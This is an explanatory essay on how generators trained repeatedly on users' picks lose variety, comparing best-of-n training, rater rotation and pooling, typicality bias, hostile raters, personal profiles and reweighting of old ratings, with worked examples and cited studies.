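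If the example also includes the one-in-a-million woodcuts, with a reward of 2, a loop without exploration would probably lose them. With exploration, the company discovers that users love them. At β = 0.1, the best solution is then 86 percent woodcuts, 13 percent glossy pictures, and less than 1 percent everything else. Users are better off, but woodcuts have replaced glossy pictures as the house style.

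Exploration can therefore help a company learn how much users like styles they hadn't seen before. But to keep a style that users have seen and like less, the company has to change what it optimises, for example by adding a term for variety to the training objective.

### Rewarding the best of many

Gwern suggests training an image generator to produce the highest-rated image out of n samples. Most users make several pictures and keep one, so they care more about the best of the set than about the average.

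Suppose one generator always makes pictures that score 0.5, while another makes pictures that score 0 nine times in ten and 2 otherwise. The second averages only 0.2, but the best picture in a set of four has an expected score of 0.69, because there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the four scores 2. Best-of-four training would therefore favour the second generator, even though ordinary training would favour the first.

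The objective increases variety most when users disagree. Suppose 60 percent of users want glossy pictures, 40 percent want painterly ones, and the generator has no information about which style each user prefers. Each user scores a picture 1 if it is in their preferred style and 0 if it is in the other. A generator that maximises the average score makes only glossy pictures and satisfies 60 percent of users. One that maximises the best score in a set of four makes about 53 percent glossy and 47 percent painterly pictures, and gives 94 percent of users at least one picture they like.

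This advantage disappears if every user ranks the outputs the same way. When glossy pictures always score 0.5 and odd ones always score 0, the best set of four is four glossy pictures, and the odd style is lost just as it would be under ordinary training. The proposal protects only variety that is useful to somebody, which is arguably the kind a company should care about most.

The best-of-n score is also harder to train on. It depends only on the best picture in a set, so small improvements to the others don't change it, and a simple training method gets no signal from them. Gwern calls taking a maximum "naively non-differentiable", meaning that the usual technique of following slopes toward a better score doesn't work directly. A reply to Gwern suggested a smooth approximation. Reinforcement learning doesn't need slopes through the score, but it still has to generate n pictures for each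 best-of-n score, so every training step takes more computation.

### DarwinTunes and the cost of random variation

Several online art projects used people's choices to shape new works long before companies trained image generators on users' picks. Their evolutionary algorithms kept a population of works and bred new ones from those that people liked. For music, the most informative of these projects is DarwinTunes, by researchers at Imperial College London. According to the abstract in *Data from: Evolution of music by public choice* (2012), 6,931 listeners guided it through 2,513 generations.

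New Atlas' *Winners in sonic experiment prosper and evolve, losers become extinct* reports that the researchers started with two random loops of simple computer tones, which they called Adam and Eve. They bred these for 100 generations without human selection to build a varied population of 100 eight-second loops. Inside Science's *Evolution Produces Tasteful Tunes* (2012) adds that the format allowed only four bars of four beats and the Western twelve-tone scale, so some kinds of music were impossible from the start.

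Listeners then heard loops in random order and rated them from one to five, without seeing anyone else's ratings. Whenever 20 loops had ratings, the program discarded the ten with the lowest ratings and paired up the rest. Each pair had four offspring, which replaced the 20 rated loops. The offspring's code was a mix of their parents' code (recombination) with random mutations. The 85,533 ratings covered 50,480 loops, or about 1.7 ratings per loop, so selection was quite noisy.

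To compare generations on one scale, the researchers asked listeners to rate 2,000 loops drawn at random from the whole history. Average appeal rose quickly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off. Measures of chord clarity and rhythmic complexity followed the same pattern. Both were much lower by generation 100 in a control population that bred without selection, so the early gains came from listeners' choices.

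The loops had not simply become as good as they could be. Scientific American's *How Listeners Shape the Evolution of Music* reports that the researchers estimated which combination of chords and rhythms would be most appealing and found that the music had stopped short of it. They attributed most of the stall to a loss of fidelity in transmission, using the Price equation, which divides the change between generations into two parts:

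change in average appeal = gain from selecting better-liked parents + average difference between offspring and parents

If the selected parents score 0.2 above the population's average and their offspring score 0.2 below them, progress stops even though listeners are still choosing well. Robert MacCallum, who led the project, told New Atlas that as the tunes grew more complex, mixing broke up good combinations. For example, a child could inherit two basslines and no tune. Scientific American reported that mutation may also have damaged delicate structures. The evolution researcher Chris Adami also concluded, in a published commentary summarised by the BEACON Center, that recombination was probably separating traits that worked well together. The team later changed the program to mix like with like.

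A company that explores by adding random changes to its generator could meet the same limit. A little variation gives users something new to choose, but too much destroys what they chose last time. Asking for four coherent styles, as Zhang and colleagues' method does, is less likely than random changes to produce images whose parts don't fit together.

DarwinTunes is an imperfect comparison for a commercial generator because it bred individual works, while a generator learns from millions of examples at once. Its results also show how appealing the loops became, but not whether they became more alike. A published reply, *Effect of psychological bias separates cultural from biological evolution* (2012), objected that the design emphasised selection at the expense of other features of cultural evolution. DarwinTunes made new loops by shuffling old ones at random, which is not how human musicians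 write songs.

### Letting people start their own branches

In *Dreams in High Fidelity*, the artist Scott Draves describes Electric Sheep, his screensaver that breeds abstract animations called sheep. Viewers' votes determine which sheep live longer and reproduce. People can also edit a sheep's code by hand and add the result to the flock. Statistics from 11 weeks of operation suggested that the system amplified its contributors' creativity more than it maximised votes. Much of the novelty seems to have come from people who made sheep themselves, and a company that collects only clicks would miss their contributions.

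Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures, doesn't pool users' votes. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, argue that pooling votes from people with conflicting tastes can lead to mediocre results that satisfy nobody. On their site, each user chooses which pictures have offspring and publishes a favourite. Anyone else can then start a new branch from it, and the original stays available. A picture survives if it interests at least one person, so minority tastes don't need majority support.

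The algorithm behind Picbreeder can also add new elements to a picture's code, which enlarges the range of possible pictures. By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations of breeding. Stanley later reported in *The Picbreeder Experiment* almost 10,000 images from over 1,000 users after seven years.

These numbers show that a site can keep accumulating pictures without forcing them toward a common favourite. But there was no parallel site with pooled votes, so we can't tell how much of the variety came from branching and how much from the algorithm. Secretan and colleagues also concede that the results were not as good as those of expert artists. A commercial platform could adopt part of the idea by keeping old versions available and training separate branches for different groups of users, but it would have to maintain several models.

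### What exploration costs users

A company needs only 100 grids to test whether users prefer a single style. If it puts one woodcut among three glossy pictures in each grid, users who give woodcuts a reward of 2 will pick the woodcut about 60 times. If they liked it only as much as the glossy pictures, they would pick it about 25 times.

A company that doesn't know which style to test may have to test many. Giving 1,000 styles the same trial takes 100,000 grids, and users may dislike most of what they see. When a user needs a picture for work, an experimental candidate also takes the place of one they might have used. The company can avoid this by exploring in separate rating sessions, but then it needs people willing to rate pictures they didn't ask for.

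Raters' patience is limited. Secretan and colleagues cite an estimate that one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations in an interactive breeding system. Picbreeder let new users continue where tired ones had stopped, but most of its nearly 90,000 visits came from people with little interest in breeding pictures. Gwern passed dozens of attention checks during the Midjourney rankings and eventually found them insulting.

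Tired raters can also bias the results. Gwern reported having to make an effort not to upvote the glossy, high-quality but unoriginal picture, particularly after many ratings. If other raters have the same habit, a long session of badly chosen comparisons will overstate how much people like the house style. To test unfamiliar work fairly, a company should show it early in a session, while raters are still looking carefully.

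## Choosing who rates, and whether to change the raters

Even fresh, careful raters can mislead a company if their tastes differ from those of its other users. A platform that asks its own users for ratings gets them only from those who volunteer. Around the time of its version 6, Midjourney announced a free hour of fast GPU time (use of the processors that generate the images) for each day's top 2,000 raters. This prize is worth most to people who want to make more Midjourney pictures, and is no use to someone who has given up on the service because every portrait looks the same.

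Open rating sites and chat forums have a similar problem. Caldas Vianna writes in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* that most people who rate there are already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote. Researchers at Tsinghua University instead hired a professional company to rate images, but most of its raters had university degrees. Caldas Vianna wants ratings from people in the Global South and from people who don't use image generators, or even computers.

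### When unhappy users leave

The pool of raters can also change without anyone planning it. Suppose 600 of a platform's 1,000 raters pick the house style over an alternative 80 percent of the time, and the other 400 pick it 20 percent of the time. The house style wins 56 percent of comparisons. If, after a release, half of the second group dislike the product enough to quit, the house style wins 65 percent. The company sees approval rise, although nobody has changed their mind.

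The company can check for this by comparing ratings only from people who took part in both rounds. In the example, those 800 people favoured the house style 65 percent of the time both before and after the departures, so the apparent rise disappears. If approval had risen among the same people, the company would have to consider whether exposure had changed their taste.

There is some indirect evidence that departures would shift ratings in this direction. Chen (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people each picked a favourite from 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated. Of the people most negative about AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-generated picture, compared with 60 percent of the most positive. If a pool were split equally between these two groups and the negative group left, the share choosing an AI-generated picture would rise from about 54 to 60 percent.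 But the study measured attitudes to AI art in general, not to one generator's style, and it did not follow anyone who stopped using a product.

### Taking turns

Rater rotation means replacing or alternating raters between rounds. Whether it corrects for a narrow pool of raters depends on how the pools' tastes differ. In the three-style example, the generator starts with 50 percent glossy, 30 percent painterly and 20 percent odd pictures, and the first pool gives them rewards of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The calculations below assume many candidates and perfect learning, as in the selection model of Ferbach and colleagues.

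| Who rates for ten rounds | Glossy (%) | Painterly (%) | Odd (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pool only | 96.8 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Alternating with a pool that also puts glossy first (0.5, 0, 0.2) | 98.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Alternating with a pool of opposite taste (0, 0.2, 0.5) | 56.7 | 20.6 | 22.7 |
| Both opposed groups in every round | 53.3 | 16.9 | 29.8 |

Each round multiplies a style's share by exp(reward), so alternating between two pools of raters has the same effect as training on the average of their rewards. When both pools rate glossy pictures highest, glossy also has the highest average. Alternating produces a slightly glossier mix than using the first pool alone because the second pool likes painterly pictures less, so a company could make the narrowing worse by replacing all its raters.

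With opposed pools, the average rewards are 0.25 for glossy pictures, 0.2 for painterly ones and 0.25 for odd ones. Glossy and odd pictures are tied, so their ratio returns to its original five to two after every pair of rounds. Both pools mildly like painterly pictures, but neither likes them best, and their ratio to each of the other kinds falls by about 10 percent in each pair of rounds.

The result also depends on when the company stops. The mix is 65 percent glossy after nine rounds, when the glossy pool has just rated, and 57 percent one round later. Users would notice the style swinging back and forth. Anyone measuring narrowing should compare versions at the same point in the cycle.

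If each pool of raters has had the same number of turns and there are many candidates, it makes no difference which pool went first, although Falahati and colleagues argue that going first gives a lasting advantage in their model of an owner and a public. Long turns are risky when training data is finite. Ten straight rounds with the first pool would leave odd pictures at 0.3 percent, and a rarer style could disappear before the raters who like it had a turn.

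### Pooling opposed tastes

Letting both groups rate in every round works differently. Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, analyse a loop in which each pick follows one of two tastes, chosen at random with fixed probabilities. If two groups, A and B, each supply half of the picks, then with many candidates

new p(x) = p(x) × ½ × [exp(rA(x)) / average of exp(rA) + exp(rB(x)) / average of exp(rB)]

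Each group's reward is divided by that group's own average, which protects a favourite that becomes rare. If odd pictures become scarce, the people who like them see mostly pictures they care little about, so their average falls and any odd picture stands out more. These people still supply half of the training picks. In the first round of the example, the share of odd pictures is multiplied by 1.05, glossy by 1.01 and painterly by 0.95. If chance in sampling cut the odd share to 1 percent, the next pooled round would multiply it by about 1.09, whereas alternating would only preserve its new, lower ratio to glossy.

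Over many rounds, glossy and odd pictures approach equal shares. Painterly pictures still vanish, and faster than under rotation, with 16.9 percent left after ten rounds instead of 20.6. Pooling averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives extra weight to strong likes. A compromise style would need a reward of about 0.28 from both groups to survive in the long run, and above that level it would eventually replace both favourites. Falahati and colleagues assume in their main proof that no such style exists, and say that one should count as an additional favourite.

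This protection comes from having one person judge the whole set. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, a different person in effect judges each candidate, so glossy and odd pictures would get the same factor in every round, and nothing would help the rarer kind recover its share.

It also depends on how many pictures people see. With only two candidates, pooling the opposed groups leaves the ratio of glossy to odd pictures unchanged, because one group takes away what the other adds to the odd share. Falahati and colleagues used 100 candidates in their main artificial-data experiment and at least 16 when they compared different numbers, so their results provide little evidence about pairs. A platform would protect a minority's favourite better by using picks from four-picture grids than by using the two-picture comparisons of a rating party.

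The minority of raters who prefer odd pictures must also be large enough for that style to recover. The table gives the required share, assuming that only glossy and odd pictures remain, odd ones have become rare, and the two groups of raters have opposite preferences of equal strength.

| Candidates shown | Reward gap of 0.5 | Reward gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | over 50% | over 50% |
| 4 | over 44% | over 31% |
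| Many | over 38% | over 12% |

When people choose one of four pictures, a style's share of the minority's picks can be at most four times its share of the pictures shown. The minority therefore needs to make more than a quarter of all picks to sustain its preferred style, however strong that preference is. A company that wants to protect a smaller group has to give that group's picks extra weight.

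Fitting a single reward model to comparisons from both groups can undo the benefit of pooling, because the groups' opposite votes cancel out. Glossy and odd pictures get the same score, and painterly ones score about 0.05 lower. Ten rounds of training on those scores leave shares of 57, 21 and 23 percent, almost the same as alternating gives. To get the effect in the table, the company has to train directly on people's picks, or keep a separate reward model for each group and use each to select its share of the training pictures.

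### What pooling did in simulations

Falahati and colleagues tested pooling by running the CIFAR-10 loop of Ferbach and colleagues for 25 rounds, with each simulated taste favouring one of the ten classes. They measured variety by class entropy, which is zero when every image belongs to one class and 2.30 when all ten are equally common. Entropy ended at 0.03 with one taste, 1.10 with two equally weighted tastes, and 1.69 with five. The Fréchet inception distance, for which lower is better, was 100 with one taste and 36 with five.

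The output was much less varied when the groups were unequal. When one taste supplied 30 percent of the picks and the other 70 percent, entropy was 0.04. A 70:30 split between two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the minority's class had nearly disappeared. The theory predicts shares close to 70:30 when tastes are strongly opposed and there are many candidates. The weights did follow the theory in the artificial-data experiments, so the failure may come from the number of candidates or the training of the image generator. Either way, a company should not expect a 30 percent minority to keep 30 percent of the output.

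Another test replaced the class preferences with three public scoring models for images: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. Using one scorer gave a Fréchet distance of roughly 60 to 72, pairs gave 52 to 58, and all three together gave about 44. The images kept their variation on a given scorer's measure mainly when the loop included that scorer. For example, a loop that combined PickScore and ImageReward lost about as much variation in the aesthetic score as a loop with a single scorer. Adding raters therefore helps preserve variation in the qualities those raters judge, but may not preserve it in other qualities.

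All this evidence for rotation and pooling comes from calculations and simulated raters, not from a field trial in which a platform changed its human raters between versions. Real groups are also less clearly defined than the ones in the formulas, so a company needs to know where its users disagree before it rotates or pools raters.

### Which tastes raters share

In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) used ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to examine whether people differ only in how much they care about a quality or prefer opposite ends of it. For faces, people mostly agreed on the direction. In a set of attractiveness ratings from 2,501 people, only 1.6 percent had overall preferences that pointed away from the population's.

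Artworks divided people much more. Along the main shared dimension, from abstract to figurative, 28 percent of raters preferred the opposite end from the population as a whole. Preferences spread continuously from one end to the other, so people who loved abstract art didn't form a separate group. Photographs divided people more than faces but less than artworks. For jokes, the average rating was a poor guide to what any one person found funny, but allowing for opposite preferences improved predictions very little. Low agreement among raters therefore doesn't guarantee that a company can find two opposed groups.

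Higashi also found that far fewer people opposed the majority when a different group of raters judged the same artworks. So a second pool may disagree substantially about painting styles or hardly at all, depending on whom the company recruits. The company can't simply recruit general contrarians, because people who opposed the majority in one domain did not consistently do so in others. It has to measure preferences on the styles in question and form the groups from those measurements, because two random halves of the same crowd would usually put the same style first.

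Raters of creative writing can disagree so much that the winner depends on who votes. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that this makes a majority vote fragile when agreement is near chance. If a company changes its raters and a different story style wins, the difference may be only sampling noise. Repeating the vote with several random subsets of the old raters would show how much the result varies even without new raters.

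### A preference for the typical

Rotation cannot cancel a preference that nearly everyone shares, and one such preference favours narrowing directly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and predictable, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

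The base model is a language model trained to predict ordinary text, with no preference training. If α is above zero, people give higher ratings to answers to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally good.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated AI answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more typical answer got a higher helpfulness rating. The more typical answer tended to rate higher, and the estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another. But a typical answer may also be clearer or better organised than an equally correct alternative, so some of the estimated bias may be a sensible preference.

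With the KL penalty described earlier, this bias raises each output's original probability to the power 1 + α/β. If three styles of equal true quality started with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, an α of 0.57 and a β of 1 would change them to 59, 27 and 14 percent, almost the same as in the first round of the earlier example, where users preferred glossy pictures. At β = 0.1, the most common style would reach 97 percent. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because the bias was measured in the wording of answers, not the styles of pictures.

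If ratings of pictures show the same bias, new raters will probably share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more ratings won't help either, because even a perfectly estimated reward would include the bias. The same paper found that fine-tuning on examples, without preference training, can leave a language model either less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data. So the bias tends to make output less varied, but it isn't the only thing that affects variety.

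A company can check its own ratings for typicality bias by taking pairs of pictures that raters consider equally well made and equally faithful to the prompt, and measuring how often the more common style wins. If every group of raters shows the bias, replacing the raters would not remove it, but the company can subtract an estimate of it from the reward model's scores.

### Careless and hostile raters

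Random rating errors usually slow the narrowing. Suppose a company fits one reward model to pairwise votes and 20 percent of the votes are accidentally reversed. Glossy pictures beat odd ones 57 percent of the time instead of 62, so the gap between their fitted rewards shrinks from 0.50 to 0.30. The ratio of glossy to odd pictures then takes 7.8 rounds to grow tenfold instead of 4.6.

Deliberate errors can do more damage. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a competitor that sends people to choose pictures the platform's real users dislike. If a fraction φ of raters is hostile and there are many candidates, the change in genuine users' average exp(r) is

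(1 − φ) × variance of exp(r) / average of exp(r) + φ × covariance / average of exp(hostile reward)

The covariance shows whether hostile and genuine raters tend to like the same outputs. If it is positive, genuine users' average still rises. If it is negative, the hostile raters' picks pull that average down, and whether it still rises depends on which term is larger. In the three-style example, if hostile raters with the opposite taste made up 20 percent of the pool, the first round's gain would fall from 0.052 to 0.031.

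Well-aimed attacks can do more damage. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Wei and Zhang gave airplanes the highest reward and lowered it class by class down to trucks. They let an attacker choose which 20 percent of preference pairs to reverse. Over repeated rounds, the generator came to produce mostly images from the lowest-reward classes, but image quality did not fall significantly, so a company that monitored only quality could miss the attack. When the reversals were random, the highest-reward classes kept a reasonable share of the output, although results varied considerably between runs.

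Mixing real images into training pulled the classes back toward their proportions in the real data but didn't restore users' preferences. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence, but for a company that cares mainly about variety it is partly a success. Zhao and colleagues prove that enough reference data makes the loop settle at a stable mix that small errors in the reward can't overturn. For sets of four candidates, though, their proof applies only when reference data makes up more than three quarters of each round's training data.

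Wei and Zhang's equations describe hostile raters exactly as they would describe a second group with sincere but opposite taste, so no analysis of the picks alone can reliably separate the two. Wei and Zhang also warn that filtering out unusual ratings may remove the genuine preferences of minorities. It is safer to screen people by how they rate than by what they pick. Midjourney warned that using bots or repeatedly pressing random buttons could get an account banned, and neither rule depends on which pictures someone likes. A company can also repeat a few pairs and check that a rater answers consistently, which someone with unusual taste can do as easily as anyone else.

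### Giving each taste its own profile

A company can learn separate preferences instead of finding one mix for everybody. It might train a reward model for each group of users, or adapt a shared generator to each person, as Midjourney does with personal profiles. The Decoder reported that users needed at least 200 ratings or likes when Midjourney introduced these profiles. It later reported that an updated version let users start with 40 ratings, and that profiles became stable at around 200. Users could also keep several profiles for different projects and build mood boards from images they uploaded.

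Forty ratings may well be enough to learn something about a person's taste. Twenty judgments from a person raised the correlation between the predictions of Higashi's model and that person's actual artwork ratings by 0.09, and 100 judgments raised it by 0.12. Giving groups of raters separate reward models may not require many models. In a test with 50 raters, *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) found that 21 categories covered more than 90 percent of the reasons people gave for preferring one AI answer to another, though preferences among pictures may divide differently.

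Profiles preserve variety across the platform better than they preserve it for each user. Suppose the two opposed groups each train their own branch of the three-style generator for ten rounds. One branch becomes 97 percent glossy and the other 92 percent odd. If the groups are the same size, the platform's pictures are 49 percent glossy, 5 percent painterly and 46 percent odd. Both groups' favourite styles survive, but each user gets almost nothing except their own group's favourite, and the painterly style has nearly disappeared. Measuring only the platform's total output would miss most of this narrowing, so the company also has to measure variety within each profile.

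How quickly a profile narrows depends on where its new ratings come from. If most of the pictures a user likes were made with their own profile, the profile learns from its own output, as the main generator does. Midjourney's pair rankings use prompts from the whole community, which gives a profile some outside material. The company can add more of this material by leaving one picture in each grid unpersonalised, and users can start a second profile when the first becomes repetitive.

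People's answers also change over time. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews people about their taste and then predicts their ratings of images more accurately than other people can, and even more accurately than the same people can at a later date. A profile that accurately records what someone liked when they made it can therefore be a poor guide to what they want a year later. Before relying on an old profile, the company should ask the person who made it to rate some of the original pairs again.

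## Reusing ratings from earlier versions

When a company trains the fourth version of its generator, it already has ratings from three earlier rounds, many of them for pictures that the latest version would rarely make. It can fit the reward model to the latest round alone, or pool all the rounds and weight every comparison equally. It can also keep the old comparisons but give more weight to those that resemble the new version's output, or pay for new ratings, with or without the old ones. The best choice depends on whether the pictures or the people rating them have changed since the earlier rounds.

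### Why more ratings of version 1 may not help

Suppose users like gloss up to a point, and their ideal is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Nearly all of version 1's pictures fall between 2 and 5, so users usually pick the glossier of two. The company fits a simple reward model that can learn only that more gloss is always better or always worse. It learns that more is better, which is right for version 1. By version 3, training on that reward has pushed the pictures to between 7 and 9. Users now prefer the less glossy picture in every pair, so the reward model gets every pair wrong.

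Another million ratings of version 1's pictures would not change the reward model, because it already fits those ratings as well as a model of its kind can. Given enough ratings, a more flexible model could learn both sides of the peak from the very glossy pictures that version 1 occasionally made.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same argument in general terms. Let L₁ be a reward model's average penalty on pairs from version 1, and L₃ its average penalty on pairs from version 3. If the settings θ₁ minimise L₁ and the settings θ₃ minimise L₃, then

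L₃(θ₁) ≥ L₃(θ₃)

With unlimited ratings of version 1, the reward model's settings would approach θ₁, the best fit for that version's outputs. If some settings reproduced users' taste exactly, they would be best for both version 1 and later versions, and there would be no gap between θ₁ and the best settings for a later version. Some gap usually remains because a reward model is much simpler than the people whose ratings it predicts. As the generator continues training on the reward model's scores, those scores keep rising while users' opinion of the output stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

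### Giving old pairs new weights

Importance weighting is a standard statistical method for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. To apply it to comparisons, Ackermann and colleagues write down the probability that a particular comparison occurs. This is the probability of the prompt, times the probability that the generator makes A, times the probability that it makes B, times the probability that the user prefers A to B. Dividing this product for version 3 by the same product for version 1 gives the weight:

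w(A, B) = [p₃(A) × p₃(B)] / [p₁(A) × p₁(B)]

The company multiplies each old pair's penalty by w when it fits the reward model. With enough old pairs, this leads to the best settings for version 3, without any new pictures or ratings. In the gloss example, version 1's rare very glossy pictures would get large weights, and the simple reward model would learn that less gloss is better.

The prompt and preference terms cancel only if users still write the same prompts and have the same tastes, so reweighting corrects only for changes in the pictures. Version 1 must also have made every kind of picture that version 3 makes, even if only rarely, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

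Over five rounds in the three-style example, glossy pictures rise from 50 to 85.7 percent of the mix, while painterly ones fall from 30 to 11.5 percent and odd ones from 20 to 2.8 percent. The weights become very uneven.

| Pair | Weight when first-round pairs stand in for the mix after five rounds | Weight when pairs from after five rounds stand in for the original mix |
|---|---|---|
| Two glossy | 2.94 | 0.34 |
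| Glossy and painterly | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Glossy and odd | 0.24 | 4.15 |
| Two painterly | 0.15 | 6.84 |
| Painterly and odd | 0.05 | 18.6 |
| Two odd | 0.02 | 50.5 |

Uneven weights waste data, because a few pairs dominate the result. The effective sample size measures the loss by estimating how many equally weighted pairs would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

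If the company reweights 10,000 first-round pairs to match the later mix, they are worth about 4,300 fresh pairs. If it reweights 10,000 later pairs to match the original mix, they are worth only about 1,600.

The difference arises because the original ratings include plenty of glossy pictures, while the later ones include few of anything else. Pairs of two glossy pictures make up a quarter of the first-round data, so when that data is reweighted to match the later mix, its effective share never falls below 25 percent, however far the narrowing goes. Reweighting later ratings to the original mix has no such floor. After ten rounds, 10,000 pairs reweighted this way have an effective sample size of about 29.

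If a company wants to widen its generator's range again, perhaps because users complain that everything looks alike, its newest ratings are the worst guide to the styles it wants to restore. Among 10,000 pairs from after five rounds, about eight show two odd pictures, and those eight have to represent 400. One careless click on such a pair counts as much as 148 clicks on pairs of glossy pictures. After ten rounds, there would probably be no pairs of two odd pictures at all. An effective sample size calculated from the available pairs would then be too high, because missing pairs have no weights to include. First-round ratings are much more useful for this purpose, as are new ratings of deliberately varied pictures or of pairs on which the reward model is unsure.

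Ackermann and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of a reweighted reward model. The limit is proportional to the largest weight, W, so keeping the same guarantee takes roughly W² times as many pairs. In the example, moving to the narrower mix takes about 9 times as many, and moving back takes about 2,550 times as many. These are worst-case figures, and the effective sample size is a better guide to the usual loss.

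### Reweighting in practice

The weights change every time training changes the generator, and refitting the reward model after each small change would take too much computation. Ackermann and colleagues therefore work in stages:

1. Sample pairs of outputs from the starting model and have raters compare them once.
2. Fit a reward model to these pairs, with weights for the current generator. In the first stage, every weight is 1.
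3. Train the generator on the new reward, with a KL penalty that measures its distance from the generator at the start of the stage.
4. Reset the parts of the training procedure that had adapted to the old reward, then return to step 2.

The experiments covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering chatbot requests. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human raters and also judged how often the trained models beat each dataset's reference answers. Pythia and Qwen are families of open language models.

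| Task and model | DPO, win rate (%) | Ordinary RLHF (%) | Two stages (%) | Three stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.4 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B | 67.6 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

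The gains over ordinary RLHF are large for summaries but only about 3 points for the chatbot after three stages. The first row averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. In a further test, where GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0 percent with ordinary RLHF to 70.4 percent after three stages.

It's less clear how much of this comes from the weights. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its many words, so the ratio between its probabilities under two versions of the generator can be extremely large or small. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001. A pair that is a million times less likely under the new generator keeps nearly 99 percent of its weight, so most comparisons count almost equally.

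They also tested the parts of the method separately, with one run each of the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary RLHF won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving the reference point of the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method reached 68.6 percent with two stages and 71.7 percent with three. Most of the gain therefore came from moving the reference point, without reweighting, and the rest is not much larger than the 2 to 3 points by which repeated runs differed.

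The clearest support for the weights themselves comes from a small artificial problem in which the researchers used the full weights. Each output was a point on a plane, and the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Ordinary training stalled early, while the reweighted version came close to the best possible result in three stages.

This did not make the output more varied. Among 20 chatbot answers to the same prompt, the average number of distinct meanings fell slightly, from 11.90 with ordinary RLHF to 11.31 after three stages.

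The formula is also harder to apply to images, because it needs the probability of each rated picture under both versions. Language models calculate such probabilities directly, but developers usually have to approximate them for diffusion models. An image company could instead classify its pictures by style and use each style's share of the output, as in the three-style example, but the weights would not reflect changes within a style, such as glossy portraits becoming glossier.

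DIAL, the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025), uses the old ratings and unrated examples of the new material, without using probabilities. One part of the network is trained to tell old and new outputs apart, while the rest is trained to describe outputs in a way that makes them indistinguishable but still predicts the old ratings. When trained on English preferences and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 percent. With ten rated examples and a large unrated collection from the same source, accuracy rose from 84.5 to 92.0 percent.

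These tests examined transfer between languages and kinds of writing, not between versions of one generator. The method could fail badly in the gloss example. If versions 1 and 3 differ mainly in gloss, a reward model that learns to make them indistinguishable may lose the information it needs to detect that version 3 is too glossy.

### Pooling compared with discarding

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared three ways of handling old ratings over four rounds of training. In each round, a small language model answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose between the answers in place of human raters. The researchers then fitted a much smaller reward model to the comparisons and used it to train the next version of the language model. One method used only the latest round's comparisons, another pooled the comparisons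 from all rounds so far, and a third drew a fixed-size sample from that pool. They repeated most experiments eight times.

Pooling gave the best results according to the simulated raters. The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest ratings alone, and both did much better than a single round. When training moved the generator very far from its starting model, the simulated raters scored its outputs below zero if it had used the single-round reward model. All the methods that used fresh ratings kept the score positive.

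By the fourth round, pooling had used 4,000 comparisons and each of the other methods only 1,000, so its advantage may come mainly from having more data. The fixed-size sample is a fairer test of whether ratings become less useful with age. It replaced many new comparisons with old ones and performed no worse, so in this setting old ratings were about as useful as new ones. A company that has already paid for old ratings gains little by discarding them, apart from a shorter training run for the reward model.

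Another option is to keep the old reward models and average their scores. With models of 70 million parameters, this did no better than using only the latest reward model. With 160 million, averaging came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In these comparisons, Wolf and colleagues restarted each version from the same initial generator. When they continued from the latest version instead, better reward models in later rounds could not undo the damage from earlier ones.

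Pooling also preserves evidence about styles that are disappearing. In the three-style example, only 9 percent of pairs in the fifth rating round include an odd picture. If the company pools equal numbers of pairs from all five rounds, 21 percent of the pooled pairs include one.

The simulated raters' preferences never changed in this experiment, which favours pooling. Suppose painterly pictures beat glossy ones in 40 percent of old comparisons and 60 percent of new ones. A company that pools equal numbers of old and new comparisons will conclude that users have no preference, although they had one in both rounds. The fixed-size sample would have the same problem. Before pooling, the company can check whether preferences have changed by having people rate the same set of outputs, called an anchor set, in every round.

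### When fresh ratings still fail

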